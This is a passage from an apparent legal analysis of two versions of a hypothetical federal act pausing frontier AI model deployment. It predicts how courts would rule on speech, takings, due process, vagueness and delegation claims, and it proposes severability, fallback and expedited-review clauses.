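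| Supreme Court decision on the merits | January at the earliest, more likely after the act expires | The tariff case |
| Act expires | March 1 | Twelve months after enactment |

The act could therefore stay in force for its full term even if the Supreme Court would eventually have struck it down. Something similar happened in 2017, when President Trump suspended entry from six countries for 90 days. Two appeals courts ruled against him, but the suspension expired before the Supreme Court could hear the cases. The justices dismissed the cases as moot and vacated the lower courts' rulings.

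A developer can avoid that outcome if the dispute was too short to litigate and is likely to recur. In 2016 the Supreme Court accepted that two years was too short, so 12 months should qualify. It is harder to show that Congress is likely to impose another pause on the same developer. The takings claim survives either way, because the developer is seeking compensation for money it has already lost.

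### The five claims

The table below gives predictions, and no court has ruled on an act like either version. They assume that the judge treats deployment as speech because users have a right to receive information, but considers the compute threshold content-neutral.

| Claim | Test | Better version for the government | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Intermediate scrutiny | B, narrowly, because it lets safer models out | Government wins | Low, because the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether models are speech |
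| Taking | *Penn Central* balancing | B, because a developer can often avoid the loss by applying | Government wins | Fairly high, because courts look at the model's whole life |
| Due process | Whether the developer was due a hearing, and whether it was fair | A, because a general law requires no individual hearing | Government wins under A; a refused developer might win under B | High for A; moderate for B, which doesn't guarantee access to the evidence |
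| Vagueness | Whether a developer can tell what the act forbids | A, because it has fewer terms to dispute | Government wins | High, because developers can count operations |
| Delegation | Whether Congress gave the official an "intelligible principle" | A, because nobody has power to grant exceptions | Government wins | Very high for A; fairly high for B, which names two dangers |

The assumption about speech affects much more than the first row. If deployment is speech, users can sue in their own right, the judge will usually presume irreparable harm, and the plaintiffs face an easier test for a facial challenge. Judges also demand clearer wording from a law that restricts speech. If deployment is only commercial conduct, rational basis review applies, both versions are very likely to survive the speech claim, and Congress could safely give the Director more discretion.

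Version A is easier to defend against a free speech challenge if the judge treats release under Version B as a license to speak. Under Version B, the Director's limit on biological weapons depends on what a model can tell people, and a developer who is refused has to bring its own lawsuit. Version A at least treats every model the same, regardless of what it might write.

Mark and Scher would probably still prefer Version B, since an outright moratorium worries them more. But the research group that published their paper calls it a starting point on a subject outside the group's expertise. The appeal in xAI's California case may provide better guidance. According to Transformer, xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants rational basis review. The case is about disclosure, so a ruling wouldn't settle whether Congress can ban deployment, but it could influence the test that judges in the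 western states apply.

The takings prediction depends on whether rivals may deploy during the pause. If they release better models during the 12 months, the developer loses the $1.8 billion it expected to earn that year and keeps only the $200 million it expected afterwards, a loss of 90 percent. If the pause stops everyone, a year's delay costs the developer about $180 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. Version A comes closer to the smaller loss because it stops every American rival. Version B still costs the developer less in most cases, because a developer with a safe model should be allowed to deploy within 60 days. Version B costs it more if the Director wrongly refuses its model and lets its main rival deploy.

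Two Supreme Court cases from Denver show when due process requires individual hearings. In 1908 the Court held that the city had to hear landowners before charging each of them for paving a street. In 1915 it held that the state could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing each owner. Version A resembles the citywide increase. A developer might reply that the act affects only a handful of companies, but the threshold would apply equally to any newcomer that reached it.

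Version B requires an individual decision, and the words "shall release" give a qualifying developer a right that the Director can't take away without fair procedure. If the Director relied on secret test results and gave the developer no chance to answer them, the developer would have a good due process claim. Changing "shall" to "may" would weaken that claim but strengthen the speech claim by giving the Director more discretion.

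The vagueness claim concerns the February trial. The developer could argue that the trial had already released the model to the public, so the act doesn't cover it. But subsection (c) refers to "anyone outside the developer" and subsection (b) to "the public", and judges normally assume that Congress uses different words to mean different things. A closed trial for 500 customers probably isn't a public release. If anyone could have signed up, the developer would have a much better argument, and the judge might well read the act in its favor rather than strike it down.

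The government could lose the delegation claim against Version B if the Supreme Court adopted the three dissenters' stricter view in the telephone fund case. Even then, the developer might gain nothing, because a court could strike down the Director's power to release models and leave the ban in place.

### If Congress renews the pause twice

Two renewals would bring the pause to three years, slightly longer than the Tahoe moratorium. Justice Stevens suggested "special skepticism" for moratoria that last more than one year. By the third year, the developer's model would probably be worth very little, and existing models would no longer be a good alternative for users. Under Version A, either side could then win on the takings and speech claims.

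Version B would hold up better, provided the Director had released some models. A record of 20 applications and no releases would help the challengers, who would argue that the relief clause provided no relief in practice.

Renewal would also keep the lawsuit from becoming moot, so the courts would have time to reach a final judgment. Congress would need new findings for each renewal. A developer that began training after the first renewal would have a weaker takings claim than one that had finished its model before the original act, because the later developer would have known that another extension was possible.

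### If the pause also bars training

A cluster of 100,000 chips that takes about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations would reach 10^25 in just under three days. A ban on training past 10^25 operations would stop almost every large training run in the country.

The speech claim would mainly shift from users to the developer's researchers rather than weaken. Users would find it harder to claim a right to receive answers from a model that nobody has built. The researchers would have a stronger claim, because the act would now stop experiments as well as sales. The government could still argue that it was limiting computation, not ideas.

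Version B would stop working as Congress intended. Its relief clause requires test results, and a developer can't test a model before training it, so the training ban would in practice be a blanket ban. A separate standard for training could rely on facts a developer can prove in advance, such as planned compute, security against theft, and a narrow purpose like weather forecasting.

The developer would have a weak takings claim over its chips, because it could still use them to run existing models. A half-finished training run is a harder case. The act should let the developer save its work and resume after the pause, or a court may see the loss as closer to destruction than to delay.

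### If an agency imposes the pause without a new statute

The government would probably lose under either version. A relief clause can't give the agency authority it lacks, as *Alabama Association of Realtors*, the case on the CDC's eviction moratorium, suggests. The agency would also have to defend its reasons.

The developer's victory would help its rivals too. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and judges have long read this as a power to cancel a rule for everyone. Courts can also postpone a rule while a case continues, using the same four-part test as in *Winter*. Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes a December 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Maine blocked a drug reimbursement program this way. *CASA* expressly left open whether the Act allows relief this broad.

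That could change soon. WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government asked the justices in October to end the practice, or at least to make it discretionary. In an earlier case, Chief Justice Roberts called the government's position "fairly radical". According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts'* (2026), the other side has until December 14 to respond, and in early 2027 the justices are expected to consider whether to take the case. If the government wins, each developer may have to sue separately over an agency pause, even after a court has found the pause unlawful.

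### Repairing the two acts

Both versions lack provisions that would help them survive a partial defeat in court. S. 4214, the data center bill, has the same gaps. Its text, as published by the U.S. Senate, contains long findings but no severability clause, fallback or procedure for challenges. The following additions would suit Version A, with Version B's subsections (e) and (f) written into the act but inactive.

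> (g) If a court holds part of this Act invalid, or invalid as applied to a person or model, the rest remains in force.
>
> (h) If a court blocks subsection (a) because this Act offers no relief, subsections (e) and (f) take effect for all covered models ten days later, unless a higher court has suspended the order. The Director shall publish the limits in subsection (e) within 60 days of enactment, whether or not a court blocks subsection (a).
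>
> (i) Only a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia may hear a constitutional challenge to this Act. The panel shall expedite the case, and a party may appeal its decision directly to the Supreme Court.

Courts often save the rest of a law even without a severability clause, but the clause reduces the uncertainty. The words "as applied" let a judge exempt one hospital's model without ending the pause for everyone else.

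Severability can leave a successful challenger without relief. Federal law banned most automated calls to cell phones but exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the government. Political consultants argued that this discriminated by content. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed, but it struck down the exemption and kept the ban, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls. If a developer proved that Version B's limits discriminate by content, a court might likewise strike down those limits, which would turn Version B into Version A.

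If a court struck down only the limit on biological weapons, the Director might have to allow the release of a model that could help design a virus, as long as it couldn't break into computers. Version B should therefore suspend new releases for, say, 60 days while the Director writes a replacement limit based on what a model can do rather than what it can explain.

Congress has used a fallback like subsection (h) before. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 gave the Comptroller General a role in ordering automatic budget cuts. Its drafters expected a challenge, so they provided that if a court struck down that role, Congress would vote on the cuts instead. The Supreme Court struck down the role in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the fallback took effect.

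The trigger in subsection (h) is an order that "blocks" the pause, which includes a preliminary injunction. If the trigger required a final judgment, the act might expire first. Converting the pause for all covered models also prevents one developer that wins in court from having the market to itself. The Director needs working tests by the time the pause converts, so the duty to publish limits applies from the start.

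Supporters of a blanket pause may dislike the fallback because it could make them more likely to lose in court. A judge who worries about freeing a dangerous model will be less reluctant to strike down the blanket pause if she knows a screened pause will replace it. But without a fallback, a loss could leave the plaintiff's model with no screening at all. A drafter who thinks Version A will probably survive might leave the fallback out, but the low confidence that it would survive a free speech challenge is a good reason to include it.

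Besides justifying the threshold and the length, the findings should explain why existing models can stay on the market and, for Version A, why Congress refused exceptions. Salazar refused exceptions in 2010 because officials didn't yet know enough to write the criteria. Congress could give the same reason, but it would hold only until the Director published limits. S. 4214's findings are a poor model because they quote the 2023 open letter's warning about machines that "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". A developer would cite that as evidence that Congress wanted to suppress speech.

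Fast-track review has varied in speed. Challengers sued over Gramm-Rudman-Hollings on the day the president signed it, and the Supreme Court ruled less than seven months later. Congress sent challenges to the TikTok law straight to an appeals court, and the Supreme Court ruled within nine months of enactment. But when Congress provided a three-judge court and a direct appeal for its 1996 law on indecent material online, a final ruling took more than 16 months.

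A three-judge trial court suits an AI case better than an appeals court because it can hear from engineers and examine disputed test results. Under the specimen act, a seven-month case would end in early October, with five months of the pause remaining. A ruling by then helps a developer whose model is aging. It also helps supporters who want to renew the pause, because Congress would know what the Supreme Court allows before it voted. A government that wanted the pause to last only 12 months might prefer ordinary, slower litigation.
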